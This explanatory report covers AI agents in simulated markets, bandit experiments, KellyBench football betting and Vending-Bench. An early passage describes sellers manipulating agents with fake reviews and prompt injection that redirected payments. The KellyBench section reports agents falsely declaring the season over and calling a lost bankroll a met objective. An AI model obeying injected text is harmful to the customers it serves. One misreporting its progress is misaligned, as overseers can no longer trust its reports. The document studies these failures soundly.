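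The percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 15 choices, so neither the exact figures nor the ranking of the models is reliable. The preference for first offers is still almost certainly real, because an agent choosing at random among three offers would take the first at least nine times out of 15 only about 3% of the time. The businesses making the offers may also have been identical, as they were in a related test of whether agents prefer businesses at the top of a list. If so, taking the first offer did not hurt the customers in this test.

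In a real market, taking the first offer would cost agents money. Suppose offers for the same meal are spread evenly between $15 and $25. The first offer to arrive would average $20 and the cheapest of three would average $17.50, so an agent that never waits would pay an average of $2.50 more per meal than one that waits for three offers.

Some businesses also tried to manipulate the agents through their descriptions. They invented awards and reviews, warned of food poisoning at competitors, or used *prompt injection*, which is text disguised as an instruction to the agent. Prompt injection redirected every payment to the manipulative business when the customer's agent ran on GPT-4o or on either of two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b. Fake awards and reviews also influenced the two small models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every attempt, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was affected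 only by the most aggressive injection, and only partly.

These results are better evidence of how much models differ than of how safe agents are now, because all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and nobody in the market learned from earlier sales. Real sellers would learn, and one who noticed that agents take the first acceptable offer could reply instantly and raise his price.

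## Can agents learn the best option from noisy feedback?

Learning from experience can be hard even when nobody bargains, lies or retaliates. Suppose the bicycle shop's agent orders brake pads every week from one of two suppliers, without knowing how often each delivers on time. The agent learns about a supplier only by ordering from it, and a single late delivery may be bad luck. Each week, the agent can order from the supplier with the better record so far (*exploitation*) or try the other one to learn more (*exploration*).

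Learning the best option from noisy feedback is a *multi-armed bandit* problem. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, because a gambler choosing among several machines with unknown odds faces the same problem.

Trying a supplier that looks worse lowers the expected result now but may improve later ones. Suppose the agent knows that supplier A delivers on time 60% of the time. Supplier B is new, and its on-time rate is equally likely to be 80% or 30%. B's expected rate is 55%, so ordering once from B instead of A means 0.05 fewer on-time deliveries on average. If that order arrives on time, B's expected rate rises to 66% and the agent should stay with B. If it arrives late, the agent can go back to A. Averaged over both cases, the trial adds 0.035 on-time deliveries to each later order, so the gain outweighs the initial loss if at least two more orders follow.

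*Regret* measures how much an agent loses by not always choosing the best option:

regret after T orders = T × μ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T),

where μ* is the best supplier's true on-time rate and μₜ is the true rate of the supplier chosen for order t. Because the formula uses true rates instead of actual deliveries, it judges the choices and leaves out the luck of each delivery. If the true rates are 60% for A and 80% for B, each order from A adds 0.2 to the regret.

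A *greedy* agent always picks the option with the best average so far. Suppose it tries each supplier once. There is a 12% chance (0.6 × 0.2) that A delivers on time and B delivers late. If that happens, B's average is zero and A's always stays above zero, so the agent never orders from B again. Over 100 orders, its regret is then about 20 on-time deliveries.

### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed a simple way around this in 1933. For each order, the program does the following:

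1. It works out how plausible each possible on-time rate is for each supplier, given that supplier's record.
2. It draws one rate at random for each supplier, with plausible rates more likely to come up.
3. It orders from the supplier with the higher draw.
4. It adds the result to the record.

If all rates are equally plausible at the start, then after s on-time and f late deliveries the beliefs follow a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution, with an average of (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). Suppose A has delivered on time three times out of four and B once out of two. The averages are 67% and 50%, but B's record is so short that its draw will often be the higher one. Suppose that it is, and the program orders from B:

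| | A's record | B's record | Chance of choosing B next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 29% |
| If B delivers late | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 17% |
| If B delivers on time | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 40% |

A single late delivery makes B less likely to get the next order but doesn't rule it out. The agent explores less as evidence grows. If A has delivered on time in 30 of 40 orders and B in 10 of 20, the chance of choosing B is about 3%.

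The other standard method, upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus to each option's average and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger for options with fewer trials.

### Early models that stopped exploring

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on this kind of problem. In the main version, the model chose among five buttons, the best of which gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. The researchers varied the story, the wording, the presentation of past results and whether the model could reason before answering.

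In the only setup that produced good exploration, the prompt hinted that GPT-4 should explore, another program summarised the history as a count and an average for each button, and GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning. In 40 runs of 200 rounds each, it earned about as much as Thompson sampling. The same setup failed without the summary.

In more than 60% of runs with the most basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button early on and never returned to it. Such a run earns nearly 100 fewer payouts than the 300 that the best button would give on average over 500 rounds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues counted these failures because the rewards were too noisy to separate good setups from bad ones in the 10 or 20 runs they could do. All three models are now old, but the experiment shaped what later researchers looked for.

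### What reasoning changes, and what it leaves

*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three ordinary models and three that reason before answering on tasks that people had already done. In the simpler task, 45 people had played 20 games of ten rounds each, choosing between two options whose average payoffs stayed fixed. The ordinary models gave up about as much payoff as people did by choosing the worse option. The reasoning models also explored like people, choosing an option partly because its average payoff was uncertain.

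Other experiments found habits that a test of total reward can miss. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 two options that each paid out a quarter of the time. The models almost always started with the option labelled X, and early payouts kept them there. In one setting, DeepSeek chose X in 50% of trials on average, but individual runs appear to have heavily favoured one option. The spread between runs, apparently a standard deviation, was 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5 that would occur if every run stuck to a single option. Among people it was 0.18. Sticking to one option was harmless here because both were equally good.

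Models can also react too strongly to the latest result. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that people often switched after a rare event, even a good one, while the models chose whichever option had just done best. In an extreme version of this habit, a shop would stay with a supplier after an on-time delivery and switch after a late one. If one supplier delivered on time 60% of the time and the other 80%, the shop would place a third of its orders with the worse one. It would get 6.7 fewer on-time deliveries per 100 orders than if it always used the better supplier, and this gap would not shrink as it placed more orders.

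An option's name can influence a model's choices more than the option's results do. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave models three options paying 75, 50 and 25 on average. They labelled the options with random letters and digits, with helpful names such as "Highest" for the best option, or with the best and worst names swapped. This table shows the models' regret when the options were fields on a farm and each field always paid the same amount. A regret of 0 means always choosing the best field, and 1 means always choosing the worst.

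| | Random labels | Helpful ranks | Misleading ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| UCB, which ignores labels | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

An agent would score 0.15 over ten rounds by trying each field once and then staying with the best. Qwen matched this with random labels, so it could solve the problem, but it did far worse with misleading names. Gemini was mostly unaffected by the names, though its regret reached 0.56 in a clothing task where the misleading labels drew on general knowledge. Each condition had only ten runs, but that is enough to detect a difference as large as Qwen's. An agent choosing between a shop's real suppliers could face the same problem, because a poor supplier can call itself "Premium Parts".

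Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every option's payoff, so the payoffs became −25, −50 and −75. The best option stayed the same, but the models explored much more. An agent may therefore behave differently if a delivery that arrives two days late is recorded as −2 rather than as 8 out of 10.

A poor choice can come from gathering the wrong evidence or from drawing the wrong conclusion. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) separates these errors by letting players sample buttons without reward and then asking which button is biased. Models needed extended reasoning to do well, and even leading ones did worse than people on key parts of the task. A correct conclusion might not lead to a good choice either, since several models in the collective-risk game identified the plan with the higher payoff but didn't follow it.

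Training can improve the results. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained some models on bandit problems by having them imitate good play and others by rewarding it. The trained models handled games six times longer than those in training, and training by reward carried over better to new kinds of bandit. But training also made the models favour exploitation, which means choosing the option that looks best so far over exploring others. An agent can have low average regret because this usually works, and still get stuck on a worse option in the minority of cases where the best one gives poor results at first.

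None of these bandit experiments used the strongest current models, which may well explore better. But agents still tend to repeat what has worked. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests agents in unfamiliar environments, found that agents reuse old strategies more often than people, who try more varied ones from one attempt to the next.

### When the best option changes

If a supplier's reliability can change, the agent has to keep exploring after it has found the best one. In the harder task used by Zhang and colleagues, four options started with average payoffs of 20, 40, 60 and 80, which then drifted randomly while being pulled towards 50. The pull alone would halve the best option's lead over 50 about every 42 rounds in a 300-round game. The ordinary models built up regret much faster than the 31 people who played. Reasoning reduced regret to human levels in some cases, but overall people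 still had lower regret than both the models and the standard algorithms.

The summary of average rewards that helped GPT-4 may miss a sudden reversal, according to the survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026). Suppose B delivers on time 36 times out of 40 and then moves to a new warehouse, after which every delivery is late. It takes 20 late deliveries in a row to bring B's average down to A's 60%. But an agent that looks only at the last few deliveries will often mistake bad luck for a change.

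One solution, described in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026), is to combine a standard bandit algorithm with a change detector and occasional forced trials of every option. When the detector finds a change, the algorithm starts learning from scratch. The forced trials are necessary because a shop that orders only from B will never find out that A has improved.

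A test of this ability also needs a different scoring method. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of simulated business tasks, scores its fixed purchasing task by the agent's single best choice. Its pricing task requires the agent to keep making good choices as conditions change in a pattern it can learn.

### Choosing which model should play

A user can also treat the choice of model as a bandit problem. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, tested this with ten open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run, from the Granite, Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. The models played five two-player games:

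- In Chicken, each player can escalate or give way, and the worst outcome is that both escalate.
- In Colonel Blotto, the players divide a budget over several battlefields.
- In Cournot duopoly, two firms decide how much to produce, and the price depends on the total.
- In Stag Hunt, cooperating pays more than playing safe, but only if the other player cooperates too.
- In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

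Each pair of models first played 300 single rounds of each game. The rankings changed from game to game. Granite 4.1 3B, one of the two smallest models, earned the most in Chicken and the Vickrey auction but scored only 26.0 out of 100 in Cournot duopoly. Llama 3.3 70B came first in Cournot duopoly with 48.9 and second to last in Chicken. Model size correlated only weakly with payoff (0.37), and models from the same family could play quite differently. Granite's 8B model escalated in 96% of Chicken rounds, while its 3B and 30B models never did.

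Mammadli and colleagues then asked how many runs it takes to tell two models apart. The share of pairs with a detectable difference levelled off at about 150 runs. That doesn't mean that 150 runs separate every pair, since some differences stayed undetectable even with 300. The smallest difference they could reliably detect is

2.8 × √[(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / M],

where K is the number of runs against each opponent, M is the number of opponents (eight here), σ_A and σ_B measure how much each model's results vary between runs, and ω measures how much the gap between the two models depends on the opponent. More runs shrink the σ terms but not ω. With eight opponents, the limit is about 1 × ω however many runs the tester does, so past a certain point he needs more opponents.

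In the second part, a *selector* chose one of the ten models before each of 300 rounds, without knowing who the opponent was. One selector used Thompson sampling. Another was Llama 3.3 70B, which received a description of the game, the models' prices and a log of past rounds. The score, "net gain", gives equal weight to the payoff and low running costs. This table shows it on a scale of 0 to 100. The averages for the fixed models were calculated from the published results.

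| | Chicken | Blotto | Cournot | Stag Hunt | Vickrey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as selector | 61.0 | 46.9 | 26.9 | 46.6 | 54.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 85.1 | 71.2 | 47.7 | 76.1 | 74.8 |
| Average of the ten fixed models | 79.6 | 63.1 | 54.6 | 76.7 | 74.2 |
| Best fixed model | 91.9 | 75.1 | 72.6 | 90.9 | 85.8 |

In every game, Thompson sampling did better than the language model but worse than the best fixed model. Its loss to the best fixed model is partly unavoidable, because nobody knows beforehand which model is best and 300 rounds allow only 30 trials of each. But Thompson sampling also did little better overall than picking one model at random and keeping it. The fixed models may have faced a somewhat different mix of opponents, so small gaps in the table are weak evidence of a real difference.

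The language model lost to Thompson sampling less clearly than the scores suggest, because half of the score depends on costs. In Blotto, both selectors earned a payoff of about 50, so nearly all of the 24-point gap comes from costs. On payoff alone, Thompson sampling did much better in Cournot (39.4 to 18.1), but the language model did better in Stag Hunt (87.0 to 78.0). The costs are also very small. In a later test, the language model's costs were about $0.0004, apparently per round, compared with less than $0.00003 for Thompson sampling. A shop negotiating a $2,000 order would give that difference less weight than the price.

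Each selector played each opponent in only one run, or "seed", so the published margins of error, mostly about one point, don't measure how much results vary between runs. A selector that happens to settle on a poor model early could score badly for the rest of its 300 rounds. The large gaps probably reflect real differences, but more runs are needed to confirm the smaller ones.

When selectors played Cournot duopoly against each other, so that the opponent was also learning, Thompson sampling scored 72.4 and the language model scored 40.9. Two versions of Thompson sampling designed for changing conditions scored lower than the plain one, at 65.9 and 63.1. One of them used only the last 50 rounds, an average of five for each of the ten models, which may be too little evidence to choose among them.

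Exploring also helps less when the options are alike. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) had agents learn which of their peers to rely on. Among four OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 mini, a method built to explore had about the same regret as prompting the agents to explore, perhaps because most of the models were similarly capable.

### The theoretical case for agents that learn

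Kang (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proving that agents can learn to play well against each other in repeated games without special training. Playing well here means reaching a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

His agents use a form of Thompson sampling to respond to their opponents. Each agent assigns a probability to each strategy the other player might be using. It draws one of these strategies, works out the best response to it over the rest of the game, and updates the probabilities after seeing what happens. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, drawing one strategy instead of weighing them all lowers the agent's expected payoff by at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. This limit is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18 when an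 agent puts 90% on one strategy and 10% on another, and it shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The opponent's true strategy is on the agent's list.
- Play eventually reveals which strategy it is, or at least rules out any that would call for a different response.
- Everyone sees everyone's moves, and the game has no fixed end.
- The game is not one of pure outguessing, such as rock-paper-scissors.
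- The agent carries out the plan it has chosen.

Under these assumptions, play eventually comes close to an equilibrium. Kang extends the proof to players who don't know the payoffs and see only noisy observations of their own. The agent then keeps a second list, of possible payoff tables, and draws one entry from each list before planning. The true table has to be on this second list, and the agent has to know what kind of noise to expect.

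He tested the method with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with 20 runs of at least 200 rounds per setting. He compared it with the same model choosing directly, and with the model predicting the opponent's next move before choosing its own. When the payoffs were known, all three methods were nearly always at an equilibrium by rounds 190 to 200, except in one game where the direct method failed completely. This standard is easy to meet because any equilibrium counts as success, including permanent mutual defection.

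The harder test measured how often the players followed a specific cooperative plan described in the prompt. When the payoffs were known, players using Kang's method followed it in at least 99.5% of the rounds checked, and players using the other two methods never did. When the players had to learn the payoffs from noisy observations, the rates were 73% to 79% with Kang's method and 0% to 15% with the others.

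These agents had a lot of help. The prompt listed the possible strategies and told them which cooperative one to expect from the other player. The list of payoff tables was centred on the true one. The model identified the opponent's strategy, but a separate procedure simulated the possible responses and picked the best. The results are therefore better evidence for building this kind of planning around a model than for trusting its unaided choices. They also come from self-play, where it is easy to ensure that the other player's strategy is on the list, whereas a real supplier may use one that isn't.

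Even where the proof applies, it doesn't establish how long learning will take, and a stable outcome may be a bad one. In Kang's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators and two permanent defectors are both in equilibrium, but the user's agent gets 3 points per round in the first pair and 0 in the second.

### Should the agent choose, or call an algorithm?

For the weekly order of brake pads, the agent should leave the choice to an algorithm such as Thompson sampling. There are few options, the results are easy to score, and the choice comes up often enough to make learning worthwhile. The algorithm ignores suppliers' names and needs very little computation. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which proposes a way to make language models explore better, adds that a model has to express its choice in words that another program may misread, while an algorithm picks an option directly. An agent that can write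 code could set up the algorithm in a few lines. As with the written strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, the user could then test it on thousands of simulated orders before using it.

The agent can still help by finding suppliers, deciding whether a delivery with two missing boxes counts as on time, and noticing when an email about a new warehouse means the algorithm should start again. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes systems that divide the work this way, with the model turning goals and circumstances described in words into input the algorithm can use.

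What the agent has read about suppliers can also help, since helpful names cut Qwen's and OLMo's regret to well below UCB's. The shop can add that knowledge to Thompson sampling as a few imaginary deliveries, and a misleading review would then do limited harm. If good reviews count as four on-time deliveries and one late one, and the supplier then delivers on time in only 10 of 20 real orders, its estimated on-time rate falls from 80% to 56%.

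An algorithm helps less when the shop chooses only once or twice, because it has no time to learn. It also helps less when suppliers react to how the shop chooses. For example, a supplier who knows that the shop tests newcomers could deliver perfectly for a month and then cut corners. Plain Thompson sampling did best among the selectors that faced a learning opponent, but that result comes from one game and one run per pairing. If its suppliers might react this way, the shop would need to test the agent and algorithm together against suppliers who try to exploit them.

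## How do agents fare over long tasks in a changing environment?

In the bandit experiments, agents made the same kind of choice repeatedly and saw a score after each one. If the bicycle shop's owner gives an agent a budget for a year, the agent must also decide what to measure, how much to risk at a time and when to abandon a plan that has stopped working. Researchers study such tasks with simulations of hundreds or thousands of steps, in which agents bet, trade or run a small business.

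### A season of football bets

Football betting suits such a test because results come in steadily and the teams keep changing. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) at the London start-up General Reasoning gave language models a bankroll (money set aside for betting) and had them bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season.

A run lasts 120 matchdays and starts with £220. The agent receives match results going back to 1993, bookmakers' odds from 2002 and statistics on individual players from 2008. It can write and run programs but has no internet access. Every matchday follows the same cycle:

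1. The agent sees the day's matches and the odds shortly before kick-off.
2. It can build or improve a program that forecasts the results.
3. It bets on a home win, a draw, an away win, or more or fewer than 2.5 goals.
4. It learns which bets won and what its bankroll now is.
5. It receives the statistics of the matches just played.

The agent has to place at least one bet per matchday, but a penny is enough.

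Forecasting as well as the market is not enough to make a profit, because bookmakers build a margin into their odds. Odds of 2.0 return £2 for every £1 staked if the bet wins, which is fair for an event with a 50% chance. With the margin in KellyBench, about 5.3%, a bookmaker would offer only about 1.90 on that event. A bettor would then have to win almost 53% of the time to break even, and one who picked bets at random would lose about 5 pence per pound staked.

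The reward for each matchday is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new bankroll to the old one. Gaining 10% scores +0.095, losing 10% scores −0.105, and losing everything scores minus infinity. The rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the final bankroll to the initial one.

### How much to stake

John Kelly worked out in 1956 which stake maximises this kind of reward. Suppose a bet wins with probability p and pays a profit of r pounds per pound staked. Staking a fraction f of the bankroll changes its logarithm on average by

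p × ln(1 + r × f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f),

which is highest when

f = (r × p − (1 − p)) / r.

At even odds, r is 1, so an agent that believes it has a 55% chance of winning should stake 0.55 − 0.45 = 10% of its bankroll. If the formula gives zero or less, the agent should not bet.

The formula requires the true probability, but the agent has only an estimate. The next table shows how the bankroll changes over 100 such bets if the agent's share of wins exactly matches the true probability.

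| Stake | True chance is 55% | True chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly (10%) | +65% | −39% |
| Quarter of Kelly (2.5%) | +24% | −3% |

The last column shows a loss, even though a bet at even odds with a 50% chance of winning is fair, because staking 10% of the bankroll each time leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of it after one win and one loss. Fifty such pairs leave about 61%. Smaller stakes give up some growth if the estimate is right and prevent most of the damage if it is wrong. For this reason Bill Benter, who bet on Hong Kong horse races professionally, using a computer, staked only a fraction of what the formula allows.

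The season's first match shows how a bad estimate gets through even this safeguard. Burnley, newly promoted, played Manchester City, the champions, and the odds on a Burnley win were 8.0, which implies a chance of 12.5%. A forecasting program written by Claude Opus 4.6 put the chance at 40.1%. The formula then gives

(7 × 0.401 − 0.599) / 7 = 31.5%,

and a quarter of that is about £17 of the £220. Opus placed the bet, along with £11 on a draw and on few goals. Manchester City won 3–0.

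As a second safeguard, Benter combined his own estimate with the market's. If Opus had given the market's figure a weight of 80%, its estimate for Burnley would have been 18%, and it would have staked about £3.50 under the same rule.

### All five models lost money on average

Grady and colleagues ran five models five times each, with the maximum amount of reasoning. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 come from Chinese companies.

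| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs that lost everything | Average number of bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 202 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 221 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 360 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 178 |

Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, and 6 lost the whole bankroll.

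The order of the top two models means little because it depended on one bet. GPT-5.4's best run had lost ten bets in a row before an £8.64 bet at odds of 10.0 on the match between Arsenal and Aston Villa returned £86.40. If that bet had lost and nothing else had changed, the run would have ended about 5% down, and GPT-5.4's average return would have been about −16%, behind Opus. An earlier version of the experiment, with eight models and three runs per model, put Opus first. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) and other press reports covered that version. AI Directory gives its average returns as −11% for Opus and −13.6% for GPT-5.4.

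The gap between these two models and the weakest ones is much less likely to be due to luck. But Grady and colleagues warn that the statistical tests may overstate the differences, because they count every matchday of every run as separate evidence even though all 25 runs bet on the same matches.

On the bets they placed, all five models forecast less accurately than the market. The market's probability for the actual outcome was about 1.6% higher in relative terms than GPT-5.4's and Opus's, and about 8% higher than Kimi's. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because an agent bets on the matches where it disagrees with the market most, which are also where it is most likely to be wrong. A program that forecast the whole season as well as the market would still look worse on the bets it selected, though those are the only forecasts that can cost the user money.

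### Correct diagnoses that changed nothing

Grady and colleagues also read through the runs and counted what went wrong.

| Failure | Runs affected (of 25) |
|---|---|
| No general way of handling newly promoted teams | 22 |
| Poor estimates for draws and outsiders | 22 |
| Failed to use the betting tools correctly | 13 |
| No Kelly rule or other principled way of setting stakes | 9 |
| Declared the season over while it was still running | 8 |
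| Wrote code for the Kelly rule but never used it | 7 |
| Let the answers leak into the data for testing or forecasting | 7 |
| Never retrained the forecasting program | 7 |
| Lost the whole bankroll | 6 |

The figure for retraining is probably too low. Elsewhere in the paper, Grady and colleagues write that most runs never updated their programs. That fits their descriptions of individual runs better, since four of Gemini's five runs never retrained and they rate Kimi as not adapting at all.

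Many failures came after the agent had found the right answer. In one run, Kimi wrote a correct function for quarter-Kelly stakes but never called it, because it kept sending its commands in a broken format. It repeated one of these commands about 50 times. Kimi was roughly 16% ahead when a garbled command bet £251, 98% of its money, on a match between Burnley and Luton.

In one run, GLM-5 wrote three critiques of its own strategy. It correctly identified that the strategy gave every match a 25% chance of a draw and exaggerated home advantage, but it changed neither setting. In one critique, it noted that teams with a predicted 40% chance of winning at home had won only about 30% of the time. In another run, GLM-5 worked out on the first day that it could not forecast Luton's matches because the data contained no Premier League matches for the club. It wrote a rule to skip Luton but kept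 betting on Burnley and Sheffield United, the other two promoted teams, for which recent data were also scarce.

Some agents lost track of the task. In one run, Kimi announced 39 times that the season was complete, while its bankroll fell from £220 to £40. In another, Gemini lost everything and described this as having met the objective.

These failures resemble the gap between knowing and choosing in the collective-risk game. But the players in that game never saw the answers about the better plan, while the agent in KellyBench had the diagnosis in its own files and months of simulated time to act on it. A user who reads an agent's reports should therefore check that the agent has changed what it does, because a frank account of past mistakes is not evidence that it has stopped making them.

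### Did adapting help?

Grady and colleagues grouped the runs by how much the agents adapted, whether by retraining their programs on new results or by changing their approach. Fully adaptive runs lost 11.1% on average, partly adaptive ones 49.6% and static ones 70.0%.

The differences are large, but they don't show that adapting caused them, because nobody assigned agents to adapt or not. Grady and colleagues rate GPT-5.4 as fully adaptive overall and Kimi as not adaptive, so the comparison is largely between these two models, which differ in much else, including whether they could use the betting tools. An agent that loses everything early also has less time to adapt.

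Runs of the same model give mixed evidence on whether adapting during the season helps. Gemini's only run that retrained made 33.7%, while its other four lost 91% on average. But Opus's best run never changed its approach during the season. Its initial test had shown a return of 9,858% because the answers had leaked into the data, but small stakes apparently protected it from the effects of this error. In its most elaborate attempt to adapt, GPT-5.4 tracked the results of four betting rules and switched to whichever had done best so far. That run lost 32.9%, the worst result of any GPT-5.4 run. A GLM-5 run that retrained after every matchday more than doubled its money, then lost it by betting on outsiders in the last fifteen matchdays.

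Adapting can also help an agent whose forecasts don't improve. The average bet loses money because of the margin, so an agent that bets less after losing will lose less. One Opus run cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount after a series of losses. That may have been right, since losses are some evidence that its estimates were too optimistic, but a user would want to know whether the agent improved its forecasts or only slowed its losses.

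The best example of real adaptation is the Opus run that lost £28 on the first day. The agent found that its program was relying on how often home teams win overall, and rebuilt the program to keep its estimates closer to the bookmakers'. The bankroll recovered from £135 to £219. Researchers could measure how much such changes help by pausing runs mid-season, copying each one, and retraining the program in only one of the copies.

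### How much do the losses prove?

A loss in KellyBench does not by itself show incompetence. The Premier League is one of the hardest betting markets to beat, and the closing odds may reflect news, such as an injury to a key player, that the agents never received. Someone who staked 5% of his bankroll on each of 115 random bets would lose about 25% on average, so GPT-5.4's loss of 7.9% is not a terrible result.

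Grady and colleagues answer that the agents made poor use of what they had. They gave two people a week each to build a forecasting program for the same task. One had two years of experience with football models and made 5.1% with 39 bets. The other knew deep learning but not betting and lost 4.3%. Both beat every AI model's average, but each result comes from a single season, and the first person's program estimated a 38% chance of losing money over those 39 bets. The Dixon–Coles model, an established formula from the 1990s, lost 15.4%, which was better than three of the five AI models.

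Grady and colleagues also scored each strategy against a 52-point list of good practice, compiled with experts from betting funds. The football modeller got 73.1% of the points, and Opus, the best of the language models, got 26.5%. Neither access to more than 30 research papers nor different software for running the agent improved Opus's results. When the researchers gave Opus the list, its score rose to 55% and its average loss over three runs shrank to 0.7%. Opus could evidently carry out better methods than those it chose on its own, though three runs are too few to measure the financial improvement.

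Using only one season is a bigger weakness. The 2023–24 season had 82 draws, compared with about 97 in a normal year, so an agent that bet on draws at random would have won about 15% fewer of those bets than usual. All 25 runs shared this bad luck, and more runs of the same season would not average it out. The drop in draws was also a real change in the environment, which an agent might have noticed as the months passed.

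The match results may also have been in the models' training data, because the season ended before their training did. GPT-5.4 recalled the score of the Burnley match but followed its program instead. Grady and colleagues had told the agents to use fixed rules rather than intuition, and threatened to take away their bankroll if they didn't. The researchers saw no sign that agents used remembered scores. If some did, those agents would have done even worse without them.

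That instruction makes one reported failure harder to judge. Opus repeatedly recognised that its program was wrong about promoted teams but bet on them anyway, reasoning that it should follow its model. Grady and colleagues count this as a failure to act on a diagnosis, but the warning against gut feeling gave Opus a reason to defer to its program. Opus could still have written a new rule, as GLM-5 did for Luton.

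The requirement to bet every matchday does little to excuse the models' losses. Betting one penny on each of the 120 matchdays would have cost at most £1.20, or about 0.5% of the bankroll, which is a better result than any model's average. Under the Kelly formula, an agent without an advantage over the market should bet nothing beyond the compulsory penny. One GPT-5.4 run came close to this strategy, betting a penny on 60% of matchdays after finding that its forecasts were slightly less accurate than the market's.

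A user who gives an agent money to invest would presumably rather hear that it has found nothing worth buying than lose 8%, or 90%, even if an agent that bets pennies has in effect declined the researchers' request for growth. Whether agents would decline more readily if the instructions stated this preference is an open question. Testing it would be cheap compared with the full benchmark, where a single run of a model like GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000.

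Football betting and share trading both require an agent to find prices that are wrong and decide how much to risk on them. Other researchers simulate the stock market directly. StockBench (2025), for example, has agents trade for several months and measures both return and risk. Grady and colleagues preferred football because replaying past share prices fairly would also require all the news traders had at the time and none from later. Almost any portfolio also gains when share prices rise, while a betting market offers no such gain to a passive agent. A trading result therefore means little unless it is compared with the return from buying and holding the same shares.

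No KellyBench results for the models of autumn 2026 seem to have appeared, so it is unknown whether the newest models would still lose money.

### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine business, in which they stocked the machine, set prices and ordered goods by email. Results varied widely between runs, and every model failed badly in some of them. These failures were not clearly related to when the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, filled up, so a lack of room for the agent's history was probably not the main cause.

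*Vending-Bench 2* is Andon Labs' harder version of its original benchmark. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the vending machine's location, and tries to end one simulated year with as much money as possible. It goes bankrupt if it can't pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Suppliers may quote outrageous prices, switch the goods after agreeing to a deal, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

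The next table combines Andon Labs' leaderboard from September 2026 with two later reports. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers the three models in its title and Claude Fable 5.1. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item from November. The leaderboard averages five runs per model, but Andon Labs ran the three September models six times each.

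| Model | Average final balance | Published margin (±) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $1,367 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | |

The best score has risen quickly, by about $822 a month. Grok's score rose from $35 with version 4.3 to $10,537 with version 4.7. According to Andon Labs, the most successful models work at a steady rate all year and get good prices by haggling persistently or finding better suppliers.

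Newer models didn't always earn more, however. Opus 5.5 earned about $1,950 less than Opus 5, although the difference could be chance. If the reported margins are standard deviations, which describe the spread between single runs, GPT-6 Astra's lead over Opus 5 is about four times its standard error and almost certainly real. If they are standard errors of the averages, the lead is less than twice its standard error, and the spread between single runs is more than twice the margins. Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 are too close to rank in either case.

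The user also pays to run the agent. Andon Labs puts the cost of one simulated year at $810 with Astra, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. After subtracting these costs, Astra's lead over Sol shrinks from about $1,090 to about $380.

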